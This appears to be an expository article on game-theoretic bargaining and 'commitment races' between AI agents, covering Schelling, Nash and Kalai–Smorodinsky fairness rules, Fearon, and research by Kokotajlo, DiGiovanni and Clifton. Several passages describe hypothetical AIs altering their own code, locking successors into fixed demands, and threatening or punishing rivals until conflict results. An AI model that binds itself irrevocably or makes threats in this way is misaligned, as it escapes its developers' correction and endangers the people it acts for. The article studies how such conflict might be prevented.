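# Agreements between AI developers on how their agents bargain and make commitments

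## Background: bargaining, fairness and commitment

AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps on behalf of a person or a firm. Some of these tasks involve bargaining with somebody else's agent. The two agents may come from different developers who have never discussed how their agents should make demands, respond to threats or judge whether an offer is fair. Several researchers want developers to have that discussion. Most of them work at or near the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group, and study conflict between AI systems.

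Their argument starts from an agent's *bargaining policy*, the written or learned rule by which it makes, accepts and refuses demands and answers threats. Two policies are *compatible* if agents using them reach agreement, or at least avoid costly conflict, when they meet. Agents from different developers may not have compatible policies. An agent that can bind itself irrevocably may also fix its demand before it learns what the other has fixed. If both do so and the demands clash, they may be unable to agree however intelligent they are. Developers should therefore settle on compatible policies before their agents can bind themselves. The proposals for developers have become less demanding since 2019, moving from jointly choosing a set of agents, to sharing some features of training, to adopting changes that need no shared idea of fairness, to merely keeping such changes possible. The obvious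 objections are that an agreement would come too early, that nobody could verify it, that a less scrupulous developer could exploit it, and that the law might forbid it. These objections are stronger against the more ambitious proposals.

The theory behind all this is much older than AI agents. Most of it dates from the 1950s.

### Bargaining problems

A *bargaining problem* is a situation with several mutually beneficial outcomes over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the owner would sell it for as little as $12,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but the buyer prefers a lower price and the owner a higher one. The *disagreement outcome* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement; here the owner keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change would improve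 it for one party without making another worse off. Every price between $12,000 and $20,000 is Pareto-optimal, so Pareto-optimality alone does not determine the price.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how two parties settle on one price, out of the range both would accept, by looking at what each expects of the other. A party concedes, he wrote, because it thinks the other will not. But if both know the limits of the range, then at any price inside it at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows this, so there is "no resting place."

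Game theorists describe the possible results of a game using the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts that John Nash suggested it as a general solution for games in 1951. A bargaining problem usually has more than one Nash equilibrium.

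In Schelling's version of the game of Chicken, two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Suppose that if one driver backs up, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both back up, both get 0, and if neither does, both lose 10. There are two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other backs up, since backing up is better than colliding. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go first, but if both act on that preference, the trucks collide and both lose 10.

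In Bach or Stravinsky, a gentler game, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a symmetric version, in which going to a concert together is worth 3 to the friend who prefers it and 2 to the other, and going to different concerts is worth nothing to either. Neither friend can gain by deceiving the other, but they can still end up at different concerts. One decent solution is to toss a fair coin that both can see and go to the concert it picks. Each friend then expects 2.5, and no impartial person would object.

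### Four rules for a fair outcome

The coin works because the two friends are in mirror-image positions. Remove the symmetry and reasonable people start to differ. In the asymmetric version the payoffs, with the Bach lover (call her Anna) first and the Stravinsky lover (Boris) second, are these:

| | Boris goes to Bach | Boris goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes to Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
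| **Anna goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A *welfare function* is a rule that scores joint outcomes and so picks out one agreement as fair. Economists have proposed many, and Stastny and colleagues list the formulas for the four that matter most here. In these formulas, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the players' payoffs, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they get in the disagreement outcome (0 and 0 in this game), and $V_1^{\max}$ and $V_2^{\max}$ are the most each could get in any outcome (4 and 2).

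| Rule | Fair outcome | In this game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the highest total, $V_1 + V_2$ | Bach: (4, 1), total 5 |
| Egalitarian | the Pareto-optimal outcome with the highest $\min\{V_1 - d_1,\ V_2 - d_2\}$ | Stravinsky: (2, 2), minimum 2 |
| Nash | the highest product, $(V_1 - d_1)(V_2 - d_2)$ | a fair coin: (3, 1.5), product 4.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the Pareto-optimal outcome where $\dfrac{V_1 - d_1}{V_2 - d_2} = \dfrac{V_1^{\max} - d_1}{V_2^{\max} - d_2}$ | a fair coin: (3, 1.5), ratio 2 |

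To check the results, let the friends toss a coin that lands on Bach with probability $p$. Anna then expects $2 + 2p$ and Boris expects $2 - p$. The total is $4 + p$, which is highest when they always go to Bach. The smaller payoff is always Boris's $2 - p$ (the two are equal at $p = 0$), which is highest when they never go to Bach. The product is $4 + 2p - 2p^2$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Anna's gain should be twice Boris's because her best possible gain is twice his, and $2 + 2p = 2(2 - p)$ again gives $p = 1/2$. Without the coin, the Nash product is 4 at either concert, so the Nash rule does not favor either one.

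Nash introduced the Nash rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) started from a different set of four axioms and showed that these also lead to a unique solution. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same result here only because of the particular numbers. If Anna's 4 were a 5, the Nash rule would give (4, 1.33) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give roughly (3.64, 1.45).

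The rules also depend on different assumptions about measurement. Multiplying all of Boris's payoffs by ten, as if he had started counting in smaller units, changes the agreements to (4, 10) and (2, 20). The utilitarian and egalitarian rules then swap recommendations, because Stravinsky now has the higher total and Bach the higher minimum. The other two rules still recommend the fair coin. Anyone who doubts that one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's has a reason to prefer these two, since the utilitarian rule requires that comparison.

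Developers can therefore honestly disagree about what is fair, and both players can lose as a result. Suppose one developer trained Anna's agent to maximise the total payoff, and another trained Boris's to protect whoever does worst. Anna's agent goes to Bach, Boris's goes to Stravinsky, and both players get 0. Each agent followed a rule that favours neither player by name, and if both had followed the same rule, any of the four would have given Anna at least 2 and Boris at least 1. Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases like this, where agents have learned different but individually reasonable ideas of a fair outcome. They reproduced the failure with learning agents that had trained separately.

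Welfare functions narrow the choice of equilibrium. If two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), both are Pareto-optimal, but no impartial welfare function ranks (1, 11) higher, because it has a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. Welfare functions still leave a few defensible answers, with no agreed way to choose among them.

### Commitment

Haggling can end because the parties settle on a fair deal or because one of them has made itself unable to give in. A *commitment* is a binding restriction on one's own future behaviour that others can learn of, and Schelling's essay is the classic account of why anybody would want one. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled coming up with the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

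Schelling uses the house example again. The buyer, who would pay up to $20,000, wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. Saying so proves nothing. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or nothing. The buyer gains by limiting his own options, which is why Schelling remarks that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". However, the seller may find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet, so a commitment's strength depends on how hard it is to undo.

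Threats work the same way. A union that threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour would rather not carry it out, so the threat is credible only if the union can commit itself to striking. If the threat succeeds, the union doesn't have to strike.

Commitment can fail as a bargaining tactic when both sides use it. In Chicken, a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop wins, provided the other driver sees it in time and has not done the same. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post in a culture where a signed oath is absolutely binding. Each oath binds when it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when it is delivered. If both sign before either oath arrives, "both are bound to incompatible positions" and there is no sale, although some prices would have suited them both and neither acted foolishly given what they knew. Since 2019 researchers on AI conflict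 have used the term *commitment race* for situations where each party gains by binding itself before the others do, and so binds itself too early.

### Why rational parties fight

Schelling's letter-writers lose a sale when bargaining fails, but states can end up at war, and it is less obvious why rational leaders would let that happen. The political scientist James Fearon described this as a puzzle because fighting always involves some loss, so some peaceful division should always exist that both sides would have preferred.

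*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two sides have $100 to divide. Either side can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30$ dollars to each, so both would rather accept any split from ($31, $69) to ($69, $31) than fight. More generally, if A would win with probability $p$, and the war would cost A and B the shares $c_A$ and $c_B$ of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$ to war, assuming that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. Higher costs of war widen this range, which makes it harder to explain why wars happen.

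Fearon's explanation has two main parts. The first is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If each side in the example felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. In principle they could share what they know and discover that one of them is wrong. But a state that does better in negotiations by looking strong will claim to be strong whether or not it is, so the other side learns little from the claim. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were nearly sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had good evidence for its view but could not use it to persuade the Russians, who had no reason to believe bare assertions, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

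The other part is the inability to commit. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate.

He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing because parties can usually add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. The shared coin in Bach or Stravinsky works the same way as drawing lots.

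Parties sometimes fail to agree because they have bound themselves to demands, as Schelling describes, and sometimes because they cannot commit to keeping a bargain. Making commitment easier could therefore help or hurt, depending on what the parties commit to and when.

### Faithful agents and bad outcomes

AI developers cannot avoid these problems just by building agents that reliably do what their owners want, which is a large part of what people mean by *aligning* an AI system.

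*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) illustrates the point with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the whole is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if both chose the same. The agents could each be perfectly aligned with their own group of people, with the groups wanting slightly different things.

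If both agents choose 7, each group gets 9. But an agent that expects the other to choose 7 does better with 6, which earns it 10. If it expects 6, it should choose 5, which earns it 9 instead of 8. The same reasoning applies at every step down, so the only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each group gets 2. Both groups would much prefer 9, but neither can fault its agent, which made the best available reply at every step. The bonus looks large relative to a scale of 7, but adding quality levels can make it arbitrarily small by comparison without changing the equilibrium. Typical learning algorithms that consider only their own agent's payoff would also end up at 0 and 0.

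It would help if each agent could make its restraint depend on the other's. Neither agent is flawed on its own, so better alignment would not solve the problem.

### How software could bind itself

A *conditional commitment* is a commitment whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning up its own town at 3. Each gets 30,000 units if both clean their towns and 40,000 if both give to climate work. A fund that gives to climate work alone gets 20,000 while the other gets 50,000, so neither will go first. But each would sign a pledge to give to climate work if and only if the other does.

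Software may be unusually good at such pledges because a program's code can be open to inspection and runs as written, whereas people can hide their intentions and change their minds. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, expect that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their inner workings legible to others and at making sophisticated conditional commitments. An agent might also hand the negotiation to a subagent with instructions that neither of them can later change. Schelling had earlier observed that a human representative whose instructions visibly cannot be changed holds a stronger position than a principal who is free to give way.

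In the simplest theoretical version, each side submits a program that reads the other's code, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate, and neither side gains by submitting something else. But cooperation fails if the programs differ by even one character. A more robust program cooperates outright with a 1% chance and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated program cooperates outright. Each program running a simulation then copies the result, so both sides cooperate.

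Conditional commitments might even help with Fearon's problem of private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a country that could prove its army's strength by admitting inspectors, who would then also learn where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. The country refuses inspection, so its rival, thinking it probably weak, makes an offer too low for a strong country to accept, and they fight. A device that disclosed the information only to a rival whose own device committed it to a peaceful settlement would avoid the war. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve and say that current systems lack such abilities. Their caution seems right, because a large neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which nobody can yet read the way one reads a ten-line program.

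In a bargaining problem, unlike the case of the two funds, the parties cannot all see what cooperation means, and better engineering does not remove this difficulty. DiGiovanni and Clifton's central theorem shows that, with their devices, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each party at least what it could expect if the others set out to punish it. For example, Anna's agent can commit to Bach on condition that Boris's does the same, while Boris's makes the matching commitment to Stravinsky. Although both commitments are conditional and open to inspection, the two friends still spend the evening in different halls.

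## 2019: the problem of commitment races

Anna's and Boris's agents end up in different halls because each fixed its commitment before it knew the other's. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on a website for AI safety research, gave a reason why even a capable agent might commit without first checking what the other had committed to, though checking would presumably be sensible.

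### Why agents would hurry

The argument concerns agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a deliberately narrow sense. If such an agent learns that another has irrevocably committed to a demand, and refusing would now leave it worse off than giving way, it gives way, even if the other agent created the situation on purpose. In Chicken, it swerves as soon as it sees that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel.

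The same agent will throw out its own steering wheel if it expects the other driver to yield and not retaliate. Kokotajlo says that consequentialists are therefore both bullies and cowards. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. A child who hands over lunch money to one bully can expect more bullying, so even a calculating child may refuse. But if the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can take most of what is being divided.

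This gives each agent a reason to commit early, before it learns of another agent's commitment that it would have to yield to. It also has a reason to wait, because with more thought it could choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo claims that the first reason makes agents commit much sooner than they otherwise should. They would all gain if everyone studied the situation before committing, but each gains by committing while the others are still studying. If two agents commit unaware of each other's commitments, they may be stuck with incompatible demands.

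Which agent commits "first" depends on which commitments each agent has learned of when it makes its own, not on clock time. Suppose one of Schelling's two bargainers by post signs an oath on Monday, and the letter announcing it arrives on Friday. The other signs an incompatible oath on Wednesday, unaware of the first. Had the letter arrived on Tuesday, the recipient would have known the consequences of refusing, and a consequentialist would have given way.

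An agent can also learn of a commitment without receiving a message if it can work out what another agent's program will do, perhaps by running a copy. Thinking hard about a rival is therefore risky, because the agent may discover a demand and feel compelled to accept it. Kokotajlo thought the race particularly dangerous in *acausal* bargaining, where parties who may never communicate bargain by predicting one another. Each party's reasoning is then visible to the others, so nobody can bluff, and everyone is under pressure to commit before thinking further.

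### Two reasonable rules collide

Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with two artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Both think about commitment races for a while and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into war.

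Some numbers show how little it takes. Two parties have ten units to divide, and the second can use at most six. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The Nash rule maximises the product $x(10 - x)$, where $x$ is the first party's share, and this peaks at (5, 5), which the limit of six does not affect. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule the shares must be in the ratio of the most each could get, 10 to 6, which gives (6.25, 3.75). Now suppose each party has bound itself to refuse anything less than its share under the rule it holds:

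| First party's rule | Second party's rule | Least the first accepts | Least the second accepts | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 5 | 5 | 10 | Agreement |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.25 | 3.75 | 10 | Agreement |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 | 3.75 | 8.75 | Agreement, with 1.25 to spare |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 6.25 | 5 | 11.25 | Conflict |

Only one of the four combinations leads to conflict, when each party holds the rule that favours it. But parties that have any idea what they will be bargaining over are likely to end up in that combination, even without conscious greed, because there are respectable arguments for both rules.

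These two agents are no longer cowards in Kokotajlo's sense. They saw that yielding to threats would make them easy to exploit, so they made themselves unable to yield. That protects them against a bully who knows about it in time, but neither can back down in an honest disagreement about what counts as bullying.

Kokotajlo introduced these as strong claims, "vaguely stated and weakly held". He said the stakes justified much more thought about preventing disastrous commitments, though he did not say such commitments were the likely outcome. By September 2020 he had added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to think about.

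One reason to doubt that commitment races will matter is that people face the same incentives, yet threats and costly fights are fairly rare in ordinary life. Kokotajlo replied that people are bad at binding themselves. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine that she could have made the threat credible. An AI system might commit itself by altering its own code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and so have less to fear from making threats. People also do fight ruinous wars, particularly where no authority stands above them.

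The reply depends on credibility, and it is weakest on this point for present systems because a rival cannot read their weights. Subagents with fixed instructions might solve this problem. A Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda from April 2026 gives them as its example of a credible commitment, provided that others can audit the instructions.

### Why conditional commitments are not enough

The same agenda contains a simpler example of incompatible commitments, which doesn't involve rival theories of fairness. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both lock in the demand before either can verify what the other has done, so their successors are committed to demanding a total of 120% of the resource.

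Conditional commitments might fix this, but CLR argues that the AIs may be afraid to make them. Each AI could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would accept less. But an AI that visibly gives up its demand when it meets a firm one encourages the other to be firm, so it may decide that an unconditional demand is safer.

In a simple example, two AIs bargain over how to divide 100. If both make firm demands, conflict follows and both get nothing. If only one makes a firm demand, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both make revocable demands, each gets 50. An AI that assigns probability $r$ to the other's demand being revocable expects $60r$ from a firm demand and $50r + 40(1 - r) = 40 + 10r$ from a revocable one, so a firm demand is better when $r$ is above 0.8. If conflict instead leaves each side with the equivalent of 30,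 the threshold falls to 0.5.

This is the game of Chicken again, with policies instead of trucks. Standing firm is worthwhile for an AI only if it is quite confident that the other will give way. That reduces the risk of conflict, but two AIs can both be that confident and both be wrong. The less they mind fighting, the less confident they need to be.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that greater ability would help. The two charitable funds had what DiGiovanni calls a collective action problem, which better technology for making commitments can solve. In a bargaining problem, the obstacle is another agent with its own plans, and that agent may also be growing more capable.

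### Would competent agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo wrote that it would be nice if any agent that accepts "commit now, before the others do" also accepted many other silly arguments for acting at once, and so was too foolish to hurt anybody, but that nobody should count on this. The 60% example supports a stronger reply, that an AI need not be foolish to make a firm demand. If it estimates $r$ at 0.9, a firm demand is the best bet given its beliefs, and if that bet fails, the result can be a conflict that both sides regret. DiGiovanni likewise distinguishes a strategy that was best given what an agent knew from one that turns out best. He adds that AI systems may face high-stakes bargaining well before their capabilities peak, which affects how much of the problem developers can leave to later agents.

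The reply shows that a competent agent could race, but gives little evidence of how many would. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole. A wider range of agents would accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so aggressive demands are usually riskier. He disagrees with people who are sure that races will not happen.

Some of that confidence rests on a simple policy of committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair demands with a probability that rises with how unfair they are. Suppose an agent dividing ten units thinks 5 is fair, and the other party demands 8. If the agent accepts with a probability just below 5/8, the other party gets slightly less than 5 on average and would have done better to ask for 5. The policy gives nobody a reason to be greedy, and it still avoids some conflicts because the agent sometimes accepts unfair demands.

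The policy also makes conflict much less likely in the ten-unit example. The first party demands 6.25 and the second thinks 5 would have been fair, so the second accepts with a probability just below 0.8. They now fight about one time in five instead of every time, or about one time in four if the second party makes the demand. Under this policy, a clash of fairness rules doesn't make war certain.

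DiGiovanni objects that the policy deters only a party that is paying attention to it. The greedy demand for 8 is a mistake if the agent making it knew how the other would respond. But the fair agent fixed its policy without looking at its opponent's so that nobody could exploit it, and the opponent may have done the same. If the opponent expected most agents to comply with an unconditional demand, it might already have bound itself to 8. The fair agent's refusals would then hurt both parties without changing the demand. The policy solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason to assume that they will.

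DiGiovanni raises a related doubt about a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Each party begins with the outcome it considers fair and, if the other disagrees, moves through a series of offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). The two should meet somewhere short of a fight, and since every step leaves both worse off, neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni grants that the procedure has these merits once both have agreed to it. However, an AI that expects its opponent to back down anyway, and does not much mind conflict, may decline to take part. It may also fear that the opponent will demand more once a damaging fight has been ruled out. The opponent could promise not to, but it would be hard to prove what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

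### Updatelessness

A deeper objection comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An *updateless* agent follows whatever policy looked best beforehand, even after it learns something that would make a different action lead to a better outcome. For example, an updateless driver might decide never to give way to people who throw out their steering wheels, because drivers who know this will keep theirs. The driver then keeps going even when meeting someone who has thrown out the wheel anyway.

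Such an agent seems to have no reason to race to bind itself. Whenever a bargain comes up, it can ask what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, and then do that. It can think for as long as it likes, and what it learns in the meantime will not make it easier to pressure into concessions.

DiGiovanni accepts part of this. An agent that can reason this way at the critical moment, and can convince others that it does, may avoid commitments that are simply ill-considered. For example, it would not be stuck with the Nash rule just because it had never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. But he considers both conditions large assumptions, because agents ordinarily act on what they know now, and others may doubt that a given agent is an exception.

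Even if the assumptions hold, the harder problem remains. Two updateless agents each avoid exploitation by refusing to let knowledge of the other's demand weaken their own. Their choices therefore do not respond to each other, which puts them back in a game of Chicken where both drivers decide at once. Each will be aggressive if it initially believed that the other would probably swerve, and nothing guarantees that they began with the same beliefs. Kokotajlo had already described becoming updateless as something like making many commitments at once, with strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. On that view, updatelessness is one more way of racing to commit. He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

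DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents would all arrive at the same way of reasoning, which would let each safely assume that the others would decide as it did. Two agents that nominally share a decision theory may still model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. There is also no single best bargaining method for all agents to discover, as there might be for arithmetic, because how well a method does depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Agents with different histories may reasonably expect different opponents.

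### Could a superintelligence solve it easily?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) rejects the premise that agents must hurry to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.) The post deals mainly with acausal bargaining, in which an agent learns another's commitment by simulating the other and can choose when to do so. It can therefore think for as long as it needs and settle on its own commitment before running the simulation. An agent that rashly turns itself into a "rock with an ultimatum" gains nothing, because other agents will choose their own demands before simulating it.

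If both sides commit blind, their demands may still overlap, and the post's second idea is meant to keep the overlap from becoming a disaster. For example, two parties sharing a pie might each commit to taking 51% and to punishing the other in proportion. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If they each take 50%, each punishment shrinks the other's share and so increases the other's punishment, until both end up with 47%. Together they lose 6% of the pie.

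This works well for small overlaps and badly for large ones. If both demand $50 + e$ percent, the rule leaves each with $50 - 3e$ percent. The two AIs that demanded 60% would each keep 20% and destroy the remaining 60% of the resource. The post relies on superintelligent parties guessing each other's demands closely enough to avoid such losses.

Its author soon had doubts about the first idea. On 13 April 2025 they put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while deciding what to commit to. On 16 April they announced a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its firm policy and will yield to a party that bound itself before realising that anyone would make such an exception. The exception seems safe, since it excludes everybody who might have planned to exploit it. But if agents generally add it, those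 who commit rashly and in ignorance still win, and the race resumes. The author still hoped that proportional punishment would stop a small overlap from growing into a catastrophe.

That more modest claim looks partly right, because commitments need not be all-or-nothing, and how much harm a clash does depends on what the parties have committed to do when it happens. Research on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how all parties bargain that leave none of them worse off) had been pursuing a similar aim since at least 2022, without proportional punishment. The claim about hurry is weaker, even without the flaw. Deciding not to look protects an agent from being pushed around, but if both parties do it, they are certain to commit in ignorance, which was the original problem.

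### A general model of bargaining with commitments

The arguments so far treat commitment as a single act, performed early or late. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes it in more detail. Two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, perhaps computing power or a say in the values of an AI they are training together. Each will eventually choose a *program*, a procedure that takes in information about the other's program and decides what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. Alice could, for example, choose a program that demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually concede, and otherwise insists on at least half and fights if Bob refuses.

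The model has two phases, separated by a time $T$, the first moment at which both agents know which single program the other has committed to. After $T$ the programs bargain. They either reach compatible demands, or lock in incompatible ones and turn to their outside options, which may mean war or may mean leaving the resource alone. Before $T$, each agent can do three kinds of thing:

- It can commit to some limits on the program it will use, without choosing the program yet.
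- It can open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to.
- It can prepare, by thinking further or by developing better ways to make commitments.

An agent could make a partial commitment, binding itself early to something general and leaving the details until it knows more. For example, it might hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or accept strong norms of impartiality in a published document that governs its behaviour and that others can audit. An early commitment is not necessarily foolish, because what it rules out matters more than when the agent makes it.

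The model also explains more clearly why an agent might refuse to look at another's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Bob may use the delay to commit to a high demand, but only if he thinks this will influence her. She can show him that it won't by visibly closing her channel until her program is ready. DiGiovanni warns that Bob may do the same to her.

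DiGiovanni departs from earlier theory mainly by not assuming that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem is about equilibria, so it assumes that the parties have correct expectations of each other. Parties in a commitment race lack such expectations. For example, two AIs that are each 90% sure the other will give way are not in equilibrium. DiGiovanni lets agents hold badly mistaken beliefs about each other before $T$, change their abilities over time and commit at different moments. He does not require them to follow any particular decision theory or to be able to read each other's source code.

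Because the model is so general, it predicts very little so far. It gives no probability of conflict and leaves its main implications to later writing. It still simplifies by assuming that all commitments are fully credible, that agents have no private information of the kind Fearon described, and that only two agents meet at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part. If Kokotajlo is right that reputation normally restrains bullies, leaving it out biases the model towards conflict.

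A comment below the post brings up the 2025 pie rule again, as a reminder that overlapping demands can cause losses without causing disaster. The commenter, apparently the author of the 2025 post, adds that they no longer believe the other things they wrote in it.

The model also leaves out the human developers. It takes Alice's and Bob's dispositions as given, and nobody in it decides whether to train them to cooperate.

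## 2020: developers as players who choose their agents

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, models AI developers as the players in a game. ("Multipolar" means that several developers have powerful systems, rather than one.) Each developer's move is to choose an agent and release it. How well a developer does depends on how all the released agents behave from then on.

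Clifton wanted developers to be able to guarantee that the agents they release produce the best available results according to a welfare function every developer accepts, and that no developer could do better by releasing a different agent, given what the others have released. The shared welfare function makes the arrangement fair, which gives developers a reason to agree to it. Because no developer gains by switching agents, they can keep to the arrangement without a court, as long as each expects the other agents to play their part.

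This work belongs to a larger programme. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), is a research agenda for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. It draws on international relations, behavioural economics, game theory and machine learning. CLR's main concern is suffering on an enormous scale, and it thinks threats made by powerful agents may be among the largest sources of it. In a 2021 overview, CLR lists the inability to commit and incompatible commitments as causes of conflict besides private information. Agents may also misread what another agent did and punish a betrayal that never happened, or they may not want to cooperate, or may even want to do harm. Of these causes, only an unwillingness to cooperate suggests that a developer has failed to align its agent. Clifton's model concerns incompatible commitments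 and uncertainty about resolve, and it assumes that alignment has succeeded.

### The learning game

There are $n$ developers. Developer $i$ cares about a reward $r_i$ and releases an agent that runs a learning algorithm $\sigma_i$, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns its next action. For example, the agent might use its observations to estimate how the world works, including how other agents behave, and then follow the policy it expects to earn the most reward. The developers release their agents at the same time, and the agents then act forever.

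Write $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$ for the whole set of algorithms, and $V_i(\sigma)$ for the total reward developer $i$ can expect when that set is running. The *learning game* is the game in which the strategies are learning algorithms and the payoffs are these totals. A *learning equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game:

$$V_i(\sigma) \ \ge\ V_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every developer } i \text{ and every alternative algorithm } \sigma_i'$$

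Here $\sigma_{-i}$ denotes the algorithms of every developer except $i$. A welfare function $w$ scores each set of algorithms, for instance by the total $w(\sigma) = \sum_i V_i(\sigma)$. Clifton's ideal is a set that has the highest possible score and is also a learning equilibrium.

Computer scientists introduced the idea of a learning equilibrium in the early 2000s. In a learning equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to a different learning algorithm, whichever of the possible games the agents turn out to be playing. Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, contrasts this with the easier goal of finding algorithms that reach equilibrium if everybody uses them. With such algorithms, a selfish player might still do better by running something else while the others are learning. Learning equilibria are hard to achieve, and *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form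 Games* (2024) points out that they may not exist for some classes of games.

The model also makes the strong assumption that $r_i$ perfectly describes what the developer values. Clifton does this deliberately, to separate problems of coordination from problems of alignment. The model also lets each developer move only once. In practice, companies replace their AI models every few months, so they could repair a mismatch that showed up early and did little damage. The model fits better where the agents have already made binding commitments, or where the first clash does too much damage for developers to learn from it and adjust.

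### Many stable outcomes

Stability narrows the choice of agents much less than one might expect. Clifton illustrates this with an asymmetric version of Chicken, played over and over. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | in between for both | −1.5, 2 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 5, −1 | worst for both |

A player who always yields gets at least −1.5 as player 1 or −1 as player 2, whatever the other does. The folk theorems show that when players repeat a game indefinitely, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least this much can be a Nash equilibrium. The players follow a schedule that produces those averages, and if one departs from it, the other punishes them for many rounds.

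One natural schedule is to take turns daring, which gives player 1 an average of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. Another is for player 2 to dare twelve times for every seven times player 1 does, so that both players average about 0.9. Player 2 might also claim more than either schedule offers, because it can hold player 1 down to −1.5 while player 1 can only hold it down to −1. Each position has some merit, and the folk theorems give no basis for choosing among them.

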